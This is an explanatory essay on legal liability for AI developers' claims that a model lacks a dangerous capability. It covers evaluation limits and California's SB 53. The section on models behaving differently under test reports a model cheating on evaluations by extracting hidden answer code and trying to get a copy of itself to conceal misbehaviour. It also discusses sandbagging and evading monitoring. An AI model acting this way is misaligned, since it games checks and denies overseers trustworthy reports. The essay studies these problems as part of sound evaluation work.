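# Legal liability for claims that an AI model lacks a dangerous capability

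## What does it mean to claim that a model lacks a capability?

Companies that develop large AI models test them for dangerous abilities, such as helping a person make a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks, and publish some of the results. Often they report that a model lacks an ability or has too little of it to matter. Such a statement is an absence claim. Regulators, customers and outside researchers rely on absence claims because much of the evidence behind them stays inside the company. If a claim proves wrong, the company may be legally liable, but someone must first determine what the claim asserted, which depends heavily on its wording.

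In its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (18 November 2025), OpenAI described its new programming model as very capable in cybersecurity but added that it "does not reach High capability on cybersecurity". OpenAI defines a model with High capability as one that "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets.

OpenAI had promised in its *Preparedness Framework*, the policy that sets these levels, not to deploy models capable enough to pose risks of severe harm until it had built safeguards. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, a High rating in cybersecurity triggers security controls, safeguards against misuse before outside release, and probably safeguards against misaligned behaviour when the company uses the model widely in-house. Because OpenAI claimed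 that its model was not High in cybersecurity, the policy did not require any of these measures on cybersecurity grounds. OpenAI voluntarily kept and extended some cyber safeguards. It treated the same model as High in biology and applied the safeguards for that rating.

### The vocabulary

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something harmful. For cybersecurity, OpenAI used puzzles in which the model must exploit vulnerable software to recover a hidden string, a benchmark of flaws in web applications, and an emulated network that the model must attack from start to finish. When the model does not show the ability, the tester has a null result.

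A model may be able to do something it refuses to do. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max refused every prompt in one of OpenAI's biology tests, but OpenAI still treated it as having High capability in biology, since a refusal reveals little about what the model knows. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin draw a similar distinction between a model and a product. A perfect content filter would stop a chatbot from delivering malware to users, but the model behind the filter could still write it, so claiming that the product lacks a capability is different from claiming that the model does.

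Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability. One developer's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lists prompt engineering, fine-tuning (further training) and the use of tools as ways to "avoid underestimating model capabilities". The elicitation gap is the ability that testers fail to draw out. Results in the OpenAI card may reflect such a gap. OpenAI's staff used a technique called compaction to let the model work through up to ten context windows (the stretches of text it can process at once), and found it well ahead of its predecessors. Irregular, an outside testing firm, had too little time to experiment much with compaction and found the model similar to the older GPT-5 or slightly weaker. The two groups ran different tests, so compaction may not explain the whole discrepancy.

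Uplift is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with other available tools. Testers measure it in trials with human participants. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes one by the developer Anthropic, in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. One group had basic internet resources, and the other also had Anthropic's model Claude with its safeguards removed. Graders scored the plans against a rubric. For laboratory skills, testers have to use harmless proxy tasks. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes studies of how novices perform on such tasks.

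A claim about uplift can be true when a claim about ability is false, and vice versa. Harding and Sharadin point out that inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware with help from a model that cannot create it alone. A model may also recite a dangerous recipe perfectly and give no uplift, because the recipe is on the first page of a web search.

Developers publish these results in a system card, a report on a model's tests, risks and safeguards. Samadi (2026), in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims*, traces the system card back to the model card, a short technical description, and argues that it now presents the public case for releasing a model. Developers also have a safety framework, a policy that sets capability thresholds, the levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* defines two thresholds. A model reaches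 High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open unprecedented ones. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, management decides, and the company can reopen an assessment when new data arrive. OpenAI was rewriting the whole policy by August 2026, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported, so "High" in a 2025 card refers to OpenAI's 2025 definition.

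### Five forms of wording

When developers have not found a capability in a model, they can describe that result in several ways, some of which are easier to prove wrong than others.

| Form | Typical wording | What later finding would prove it false | What a reader may infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat denial | "The model does not provide meaningful uplift" | A sound trial in which people do meaningfully better with the model than without it, provided that "meaningful" has an agreed sense | The developer is confident about all realistic uses, including those it did not test |
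| Threshold claim | "The model does not reach High" | Proof that the model met the definition of High when the developer made the claim | The model falls short of one defined level, though it may be strong below it, and the safeguards for that level were optional |
| Test-bounded claim | "The model did not demonstrate X in our tests" | A mistake in the report of the tests, such as a wrong count or the wrong model version | How the model performed in that set-up; anything wider depends on how hard the testers tried |
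| Refusal to deny | "We cannot rule out X" | Proof that the developer already held evidence that settled the question | The ability may or may not be there, and the developer thinks it close enough to mention |
| Silence | No statement | Nothing, since nobody has claimed anything | Little, unless the reader knows whether the developer ran a test and why it kept quiet |

A model can fall below a capability threshold and still be very skilled. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed six of the eight network-attack scenarios for which OpenAI gave a result. A claim that a model falls below a threshold can also be read either as a statement of fact or as a report of a judgement. At the front of the system card, OpenAI states as fact that the model does not reach High. Later, it reports that its Safety Advisory Group judged the model to fall short of the criteria for High in cybersecurity. If someone later showed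 that the model had met the definition all along, the first statement would be false, but the second would still accurately report the group's judgement.

Among claims that convey any information, test-bounded claims are the least likely to be proved false later. Irregular gave the model six hard challenges and it solved none, which will remain true even if someone gets the model to do more next year. But that result is weak support for a wider conclusion, because the older GPT-5, which ranked well below the new model in OpenAI's own tests, had solved one of the six. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) argues that a capability claim without its elicitation conditions is really a claim about a testing configuration. Its audit of academic papers that evaluate language models estimated that 52.5 per cent of abstracts stated conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the models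 tested. A reader who learns of a test-bounded claim second-hand may well see it presented as a flat denial.

In a well-known case, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 without claiming that the model lacked a dangerous capability. The model's evaluation results had improved to the point where Anthropic said it "could no longer confidently rule out" uplift to people with basic scientific training who tried to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It therefore switched on stricter protections, which its policy required to be "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model.

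In its account of that standard, Anthropic lists seven criteria that it has to meet. This is precautionary classification, in which the developer treats the model as if it had crossed the threshold without deciding whether it has. In August 2026, OpenAI also said that it could not rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity for Astra, then an unreleased model. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not classified the model as Critical. By 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited "preliminary evidence" that Astra may meet the threshold, which is slightly closer to an admission that it does.

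Developers are often silent about uplift. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared seven developers and listed a human uplift trial only for Anthropic. The other six don't necessarily have something to hide. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, comprehensive uplift studies are rare, expensive, and subject to legal and ethical limits, and developers sometimes withhold results because the details are sensitive.

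### Why absence is harder to prove than presence

Harding and Sharadin start from an analysis of "can" that they think most practitioners already use. A model is able to do a task if there is at least one set of background conditions (prompts, tools, sampling settings and so on) in which it reliably does the task. Write R(B) for "the model reliably succeeds under conditions B". Then:

- the model can do the task: R(B) holds for some B;
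- the model cannot do the task: R(B) fails for every B.

A tester can show that a model has a capability by finding one set of conditions under which the model displays it, but to show that the model lacks the capability, the tester would have to try every set of conditions. There is no end to the prompts and tools that somebody might try, so a null result rules out the capability only under the conditions tested.

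A single success proves that a model has a capability only if the success is genuine. If a user tells a model to answer "57" to any question and then asks for 23 + 34, the correct answer is no evidence that the model can add. Harding and Sharadin therefore require that the model succeed reliably and that its output be best explained as directed at the task. They allow that for some harmful abilities, even one occurrence may be a concern.

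Nor are failures worthless. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates what they are worth. Suppose that a model gives a harmful answer either to 1 prompt in 100 or to half as many, and that 520 independent prompts produce no harmful answer. The likelihood ratio is the probability of this clean result on the worse hypothesis divided by its probability on the better one:

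[(1 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.005)]⁵²⁰ ≈ 0.07

A reader who began at even odds should now give the higher rate a probability of about 7 per cent, so the clean result is strong evidence against it. A single harmful answer among the 520 would still have favoured the lower rate, though less strongly, because the higher rate predicts about five. But if both rates were ten times smaller, the likelihood ratio would rise to 0.77, and the same reader would move only from 50 per cent to about 44. Clean results are therefore weakest as evidence about rare harms, and some catastrophic harms may be this rare. Kaur does not claim to know their true rates, which are contested and largely unmeasured.

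Those calculations compare two rates of harm. Kaur also asks whether any method could elicit the capability. On that question, a benchmark that finds no harm hardly changes the odds, however many prompts it contains, whereas a reproduced success changes them a lot. This is right for a fixed list of prompts but too pessimistic about tests by skilled attackers, as Kaur's own figures show. If a team would break a dangerous model nine times in ten and a safe one only once in ten, one failed attempt by that team provides as much evidence as roughly 4,400 prompts from a benchmark that triggers harm once in a thousand tries. Enough failed attempts by skilled attackers can make it probable, though not certain, that the capability is absent.

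*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) treats a provider's capability evaluation as a lower bound on what the model can do. Samadi records that OpenAI attached the same caveat to its evaluations of an earlier model, o1. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests "are not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability". But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that gaps in evaluation create uncertainty and do not prove that a model is hiding a dangerous ability.

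### Three ways a claim can fail

A claim that a model lacks a capability may be false when the developer makes it, because the model already has the capability and the tests missed it. If someone had given GPT-5.1-Codex-Max better tools in the week of its release and used it to automate a whole attack on a hardened target, OpenAI's threshold claim would have been false from the start. It would have been false even if OpenAI had tested carefully, though careful testing would bear on whether OpenAI was to blame.

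Other claims are true when made but become false later, after someone trains the model further or new tools appear. Some testers therefore put a time limit on their claims. METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI systems can complete on their own, judged that further development of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was unlikely within six months to enable the scenarios it finds most worrying, barring a sharp break in the trend. Most claims that a model lacks a capability have no time limit. A claim about uplift can become true or false even if the model doesn't change, because uplift is a comparison with whatever other tools people have.

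The boundary between these two failures is less firm than it sounds, because it depends on what counts as the model. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with its architecture and its parameters, the numbers fixed in training. On that view, if a new tool brings out an ability next year without changing the parameters, the model already had the ability, and the original claim that it lacked it was false when made. Fine-tuning does change the parameters, so the result is strictly a different model, and its abilities don't make the old claim false. Yet developers list fine-tuning among their methods of elicitation, which implies that an ability brought out by a little extra training belongs to the original model. Harding and Sharadin also allow that very complex scaffolding (the software around a model that feeds it inputs and runs its outputs) may amount to a new model. A developer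 that wrote "the model cannot do X, with or without fine-tuning, using tools available in November 2025" would remove most of the doubt.

Finally, a claim can fail because nobody defined its key term. Irregular concluded that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would give "only limited assistance" to a moderately skilled attacker. If such an attacker later finished a job in half the time with the model's help, readers could disagree about whether that assistance was limited, and nothing in the card would settle the dispute. "Meaningful uplift" is similarly unclear unless the developer specifies how large an improvement counts, for which people, and compared with which other tools. Even OpenAI's formal definition of High depends partly on whether a target is "reasonably hardened", which is open to interpretation.

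## How can an honest test miss a capability?

A developer can test a model in good faith, report the results truthfully and still publish an absence claim that is already false. No test is certain to reveal a capability that is present, and the probability that it will is called its detection power. Some of the reasons a test misses a capability are statistical, and their effect is easy to calculate. Others depend on what the testers gave the model to work with, and the size of the resulting error becomes clear only when someone retests the model under better conditions.

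### Too few attempts

Suppose that testers ask a model 60 times to complete a harmful task and it fails every time. If the true success rate is p and the attempts are independent, the probability of 60 straight failures is (1 − p)⁶⁰. The usual 95 per cent upper bound is the rate at which that probability falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

If a model fails all 60 attempts at a task, testers can rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a success rate above about 5 per cent, but they learn very little about lower rates. If the model's true success rate is 1 in 1,000, about 94 of every 100 such tests would find no successes (0.999⁶⁰ ≈ 0.94). After release, 100,000 attempts by users would yield about 100 successes. The testers would have needed about 3,000 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one success.

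| True success rate | Chance that 60 attempts include a success | Chance that 3,000 attempts do | Successes expected in 100,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 95% | over 99.9% | 5,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 45% | over 99.9% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6% | 95% | 100 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.6% | 26% | 10 |

A model that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts would usually fail Harding and Sharadin's requirement of reliable success. How much that success rate matters depends on whether the user can recognise a success. An attacker who can test exploit code by running it can keep asking the model until it produces code that works. A novice who receives 999 faulty laboratory protocols and one sound one, and cannot tell them apart, gains almost nothing.

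The calculation also assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, but some prompts work far better than others. An average success rate of 1 in 1,000 could mean that one prompt always works and the other 999 never do. A tester who hasn't thought of that prompt will not find the capability, however often they repeat the others. A user who does find it can reuse it and share it.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for estimating such risks before release. It notes that test sets typically contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. The method estimates how likely each test query is to produce the harmful output, a probability that can be above zero even for a query that the model nearly always refuses. It then extrapolates from the ten most dangerous queries in the test to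 the most dangerous one in a much larger set. In forecasts of misuse at 90,000 queries from a sample of 900, the method came within a factor of ten of the true risk 86 per cent of the time. That is accurate enough to be a useful warning, but it is weak evidence that a capability is absent. The method also assumes that users' queries come from the same distribution as the testers' queries, which would not hold for an attacker who adapts to the model's refusals.

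Searching for the rare behaviour directly is also hard. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods for efficiently getting a model to produce examples of a given behaviour. No training method from earlier work beat a simple baseline, in which researchers sample the model until the behaviour appears and then fine-tune it on those examples. The baseline needs examples to start from, so it is little help to a tester who has never seen the behaviour.

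### Trials too small to detect uplift

Tests with human participants run into the same difficulty sooner, because people cost far more than prompts. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest published trial of uplift in a physical laboratory. In the trial, 153 novices had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work through five tasks that together resemble the procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety classifiers that normally screen conversations. Staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

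The main outcome, which Hong and colleagues had chosen in advance, was completing the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing virus particles. Four of the 77 people with access to models completed all three (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without access (6.6 per cent). The difference was not statistically significant.

The ratio between the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of success to about a quarter and with models multiplying it by about two and a half. A developer can't use it to show that models give novices no uplift. A significance test measures only how surprising the data would be if models made no difference, and data that would be unsurprising in that case may be equally unsurprising if models made a considerable difference.

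The interval is this wide because so few people finished. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19 per cent without models and 40 per cent with them. They recalculated using the completion rate they observed in the internet group and found that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised completion from about 6.6 to 12 per cent. It had a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling.

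Other measurements from the trial suggest a modest benefit. In the cell culture task, 68.8 per cent of participants with models succeeded, against 55.3 per cent without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Participants with models got further at 21 of the 22 procedural steps that the researchers tracked. After the trial, the researchers pooled the evidence from all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that access to AI models multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The 95 per cent credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, and the probability that AI models helped at all was 85.5 per cent. This analysis was not the one planned in advance, so it deserves less weight than the main outcome would have had if more people had finished.

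Once a developer has said how large an increase counts as meaningful, it can claim "no meaningful uplift" only if the whole interval lies below that threshold. For these models and tasks, the pooled estimate supports the claim if the threshold is a threefold increase in the average novice's chance of success, but not if it is a 50 per cent increase.

The age of the models also limits the result. Participants began with systems available in June 2025 and received GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last weeks, and developers have released several generations since. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of worst-case risk, since people are getting better at using models and developers are building tools on top of them.

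Earlier trials had a more severe version of the same weakness. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reviews a trial in which the research organisation RAND assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack with or without a language model from 2023. RAND found no significant difference in the quality of the plans (p = 0.64), but with 15 teams, the trial could have detected only a very large effect.

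Gupta and colleagues, most of them at Amazon, ran a larger study of plans for attacks with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One group planned with a model from the start, another planned without one, and a third planned without one on the first day and revised the plan with a model on the second. Experts graded the plans without knowing which group had written each one. Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if it was both statistically significant and large enough to matter. By that rule they confirmed material uplift only for radiological weapons, although the model's instructions reached expert level by one measure in the other domains too.

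A rule of this kind protects against false alarms, but it makes "no material uplift" the default result, which a small or noisy study will produce whether or not the model provides material uplift. The same study could also have overstated the uplift. Nobody revised a plan on the second day without a model, so some of the third group's improvement may reflect the extra day of work.

### Weak prompts and tools

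A test can include enough attempts and still fail to show what a model can do if the testers give the model a poor way to work. For example, in April 2024 Meta published *CYBERSECEVAL 2*, a set of tests for language models that included finding and exploiting errors in how programs handle memory. The models did badly, and Meta's researchers concluded that the models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense in their present states".

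Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, thought the test was at fault. It gave the model an entire source file and required it to reply at once with an input that would crash the program, without reasoning first, which is not how human researchers work. Their system, Project Naptime, let the model reason at length, look up parts of the code, run small programs, watch the target in a debugger and have its answers checked automatically. The top score rose from 0.05 to 1.00 on the buffer overflow tests and from 0.24 to 0.76 on the advanced memory corruption tests.

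These gains came from better tools and more attempts, and the two effects can be separated in the published results. When Glazunov and Brand gave GPT-4 Turbo the original buffer overflow prompt, it scored 0.02 on one attempt and 0.20 on the best of 20. With Naptime, it scored 0.71 on the first attempt and reached 1.00 within ten. Most of the improvement therefore came from the tools. Wording also mattered. Adding one sentence that told a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, that it had to find and exploit a vulnerability raised its best score with Naptime from 0.26 to 0.72.

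Some of the other gain was spurious, because many of the memory corruption tests had an unintended and much easier solution. When Glazunov and Brand removed it, the top score fell from 0.76 to 0.58. They also agreed with part of Meta's conclusion, since they thought models still needed substantial progress before they could meaningfully affect security researchers' work. So the low scores were largely an artefact of the test, but Meta's forecast that models would not yet disrupt the field may well have been right for 2024.

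Models have since become far more capable, but their scores still depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. The clearest measurement from 2026 concerns ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. It is not a test of dangerous capability, but it shows how much one model's score can differ between two defensible set-ups. ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the benchmark, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent under the standard harness and 99.9 per cent under a second one. The standard harness lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The second preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one step to the next and condenses long sessions, using features that OpenAI designed for its models.

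The two best scores come from different reasoning settings, so the comparison is slightly inexact. At the "low" setting in both harnesses, the gap was much wider, 17.5 against 98.0 per cent. The better result also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000, so a tester could not have closed the gap just by spending more. ARC Prize defends both harnesses. It uses the standard one to compare models from different companies on equal terms, and the other to see what a model can do with its own developer's tools. The second harness is the relevant one for a claim that a model cannot do something, because users will have those tools.

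OpenAI had already run into this effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that no leading model had got past the first level of one of the games under the official harness, but Sol solved all six levels once OpenAI retained its reasoning and let it condense its history. OpenAI looked for a fault in the test because the low score puzzled it. A developer has less reason to be puzzled by a low score on a weapons test, because it hopes for one. Even an honest developer is therefore less likely to discover a fault that hides an ability when that ability is dangerous.

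### Too little time to work

Testers usually cap the number of tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and count a run that reaches the cap as a failure. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, and the testing firm Irregular gave models much larger token budgets than usual on cyber tasks, which test a dangerous capability. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, about 8 per cent of the institute's tasks went unsolved until the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average, which an attacker could easily afford. Each doubling of the budget added about the same amount to the success rate.

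A token cap distorts results most on long tasks, because the number of tokens a model needs rises with the time a skilled person would need. One of AISI's tests, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed it on a budget below 30 million tokens. A developer that stopped at 10 million could truthfully have reported that its model never completed the attack. AISI also estimated the length of cyber task, in human working time, that the best models complete 80% of the time. The estimate was about two hours with 2.5 million tokens and about 14 hours with 50 million.

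It is also unclear when testers should stop. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models on 71 cyber challenges, and all ten were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* likewise reports no plateau for seven models on two simulated networks. In a separate evaluation of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, AISI found that performance was still rising at 100 million tokens. However, McFadyen and colleagues found that a newer version of that model leveled off on The Last Ones within the same limit, at a high but incomplete score.

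Larger budgets help on some tests but not others. McFadyen and colleagues nearly doubled the usual budget on SWE-Bench Pro, a test of software engineering, and gained only 0.3 percentage points. On HealthBench, which grades medical answers, they raised the budget from 16,000 tokens to 10 million and gained almost nothing. On FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems, a tenfold increase added nearly 12 points on average. AISI's explanation is that extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code or trying an exploit. If that is right, failure under a modest budget is weak evidence that a model cannot hack and somewhat better evidence that it cannot give dangerous biological advice. But even on HealthBench, letting a model submit several answers and counting the best one added about 14 points, so a plateau under one method does not show that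 other methods would fail too.

### No further training

A test of a model's released version does not show what the model can do after a user with access to its parameters trains it further. This matters most for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, an open-weight model, its researchers trained a copy to be as dangerous as they could make it. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker with technical expertise, suitable data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They first rewarded the copy for complying with unsafe requests, until it almost never refused. They then trained it on biology, giving it a web browser and material that included laboratory protocols with errors that another model had inserted for it to find.

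The released model scored zero on one test of biological knowledge because it refused to answer. The retrained copy scored above the human experts. Wallace and colleagues attribute the improvement across their biology tests partly to the end of refusals and partly to a real gain in ability. A developer that tested only the released version would have missed both the ability hidden by refusals and the ability added by retraining.

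But the experiment also shows how testing can support a claim that a model lacks a capability. Even after the training, the copy remained worse than experts at finding errors in protocols, and taking the majority answer from several copies did not help. The retrained model scored one point higher than OpenAI's o3 on one of the biology tests and lower on the rest. Since OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its High level, Wallace and colleagues treated the comparison as evidence that gpt-oss was below it too. A null result after an effort like this is much stronger evidence than one from a handful of prompts, though any mistake in the rating of o3 would carry over to the conclusion about gpt-oss.

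Testers still have to decide when they have tried hard enough to find a capability. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) proposes that they put as much effort into prompting, training and computing as a motivated bad actor would. It concedes that there is "no clear boundary", because some further improvement is always possible, and leaves open how much effort is enough. Two honest developers could therefore stop at different points and publish opposite findings about equally capable models. After release, a new technique may also show that both stopped too soon.

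### Tasks that stand in for the real one

Most of the biology tests in the gpt-oss study were proxies, which are harmless tasks that require skills similar to those needed for the dangerous one. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used benchmarks that participants can complete at a computer, from multiple-choice questions about viruses to programming. Anyone who relies on proxies to claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability must also assume that a model that fails the proxy would fail the real task.

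Proxies can exaggerate a capability as well as hide it. The models that novices used in the trial by Hong and colleagues had done very well on written biology tests, yet they had little effect on how often the novices completed the lab tasks. Participants often failed to get correct DNA sequences from the models, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Hong and colleagues suggest that the test scores and lab results differ because experts write the benchmark questions in expert language, whereas a novice may not know what to ask or notice when an answer is wrong.

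The trial was itself a proxy, and it could err in either direction. Participants received a fully equipped laboratory and simplified versions of some tasks, and did not have to obtain materials or join the steps into one project. This made success easier than it would be in reality. But they had only four hours of training in using models, and 40 per cent of those with models never uploaded an image for analysis. A more practised user might have gained more. A developer who wants to generalise from such a trial has to judge which of these differences matters most, because the trial's data cannot show it.

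In cybersecurity, the proxies are closer to real attacks but still differ from them. AISI describes its simulated networks as easier targets than real ones, in part because they lack some security features. When Mythos Preview completed an attack on one of them, AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to the network. If a model failed on an easy target despite having enough tokens and suitable tools, that would be good evidence that it couldn't attack hard ones.

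The choice of people and scenarios also limits what a trial can establish. Gupta and colleagues recruited participants with a little relevant education and excluded complete beginners and trained scientists. They also left out phases of an attack, such as the escape. Finding no uplift for these participants would be weak evidence that a model couldn't help a graduate student in microbiology, who may know enough to ask better questions and use the answers.

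### Models that behave differently under test

All of these causes assume that a model tries to do the task as set. GPT-5.6 Sol did not always do so when METR (2026) measured its time horizon, the length of software task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Like ARC-AGI-3, this is not a test of dangerous capability. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had previously tested with the same set-up, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

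| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's usual practice | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the range that the tests can measure reliably |

METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. A model that cheats on a task may or may not be able to complete it honestly, so counting the attempt as a failure can understate what the model can do. Excluding such attempts removes all the data on several informative long tasks. METR nevertheless judged that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other scores that OpenAI had shared and on the general trend in AI progress. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, but METR states that the review changed none of its conclusions.

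A model may recognise a test and perform worse than it could, which is more worrying than cheating because cheating at least leaves traces that a tester can find. METR observed that Sol reasoned a good deal about its evaluation environment, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Neither observation shows that Sol deliberately failed a test of its abilities. METR was somewhat reassured by how open the misbehaviour was, because it suggested that OpenAI would also have noticed something worse. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR would find it harder to tell whether the model had improved or had learned to avoid detection.

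Google DeepMind's researchers consider active elicitation a partial check, because training and varied prompting can reveal an ability that a model does not show when simply asked. METR thinks that conventional testing before release cannot show whether a model has merely learned to evade monitoring, and that finding out would require deep access to the developer's internal systems.

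## Which laws reach a false claim of absence?

An honest test can miss a dangerous capability, so a developer can falsely claim that a model lacks it without lying. Some laws hold the developer liable anyway. Others excuse an honest and careful mistake, and several do not apply because they cover other kinds of harm or other documents. California, New York and Illinois have banned certain false statements about catastrophic risk from AI, and the European Union can fine developers that mislead its regulators. People whom these laws do not help must rely on general consumer, investor and injury law, which legislators and judges developed with other products in mind.

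### California's SB 53

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it binds "frontier developers", meaning anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

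The Act's two bans appear in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*. No frontier developer may make a "materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk" from its models or about how it manages that risk. A large frontier developer also may not make such a statement about how it implements or complies with the safety framework the Act requires it to publish.

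Neither ban applies to a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was also reasonable under the circumstances. The exception would protect a developer whose careful test missed a dangerous capability, but not one that sincerely trusted a careless test. This makes the standard similar to negligence. The Act does not specify who has to prove good faith and reasonableness, although that could decide a case in which the company holds most of the evidence.

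The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for it. It applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but faces no fine under it. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. The Act also leaves open whether making the same false claim in a system card and a blog post counts as one violation or two.

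A large developer cannot avoid the bans by staying silent, because it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results with each new frontier model. It can do this in a system card. It may redact details to protect trade secrets or public safety, among other reasons, but must keep the unredacted version for five years. The Act also protects employees who work on these risks if they report violations to the attorney general, who might otherwise have little way of learning that a published result was wrong.

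*SB 53* (2025), a September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, lists changes to the bill that answered opponents' concerns, including cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and adding the exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The earlier text had no such exception for a developer that made an honest but false claim.

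### Which absence claims concern catastrophic risk?

SB 53 does not ban every false statement about what a model can do. The statement has to concern catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing at least one of these things:

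- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or doing something without such oversight that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

| Absence claim | Is it about catastrophic risk? |
|---|---|
| "The model gives no expert-level help with biological weapons" | Yes, if the help could foreseeably contribute to harm on the required scale |
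| "The model cannot carry out a major cyberattack by itself" | Yes, on the same condition |
| "The model gives human hackers little help" | Mostly not, because a human directs the attack |
| "The model cannot escape our control" | Yes, if an escape could lead to harm on that scale |
| "The model adds nothing to what is already on the internet" | Partly, because the Act excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in a similar form |
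| "The model does not help people make conventional explosives" | No, because the Act does not list these weapons |
| "The model will not encourage self-harm" | No, because this is not one of the listed kinds of conduct |

California's definition of catastrophic risk includes helping a person build a biological weapon, but generally not helping a person break into a network. OpenAI claimed that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fell short of High capability in cybersecurity. A model could reach High by making human criminals much more productive, so such a claim, even if false, might not concern catastrophic risk under this definition.

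The exclusion for public information resembles the comparison in the idea of uplift, but it is narrower. It covers information that a user could find elsewhere in substantially similar form. A model's diagnosis of why a particular user's experiment failed probably has no public equivalent, even if every fact behind it is in a textbook.

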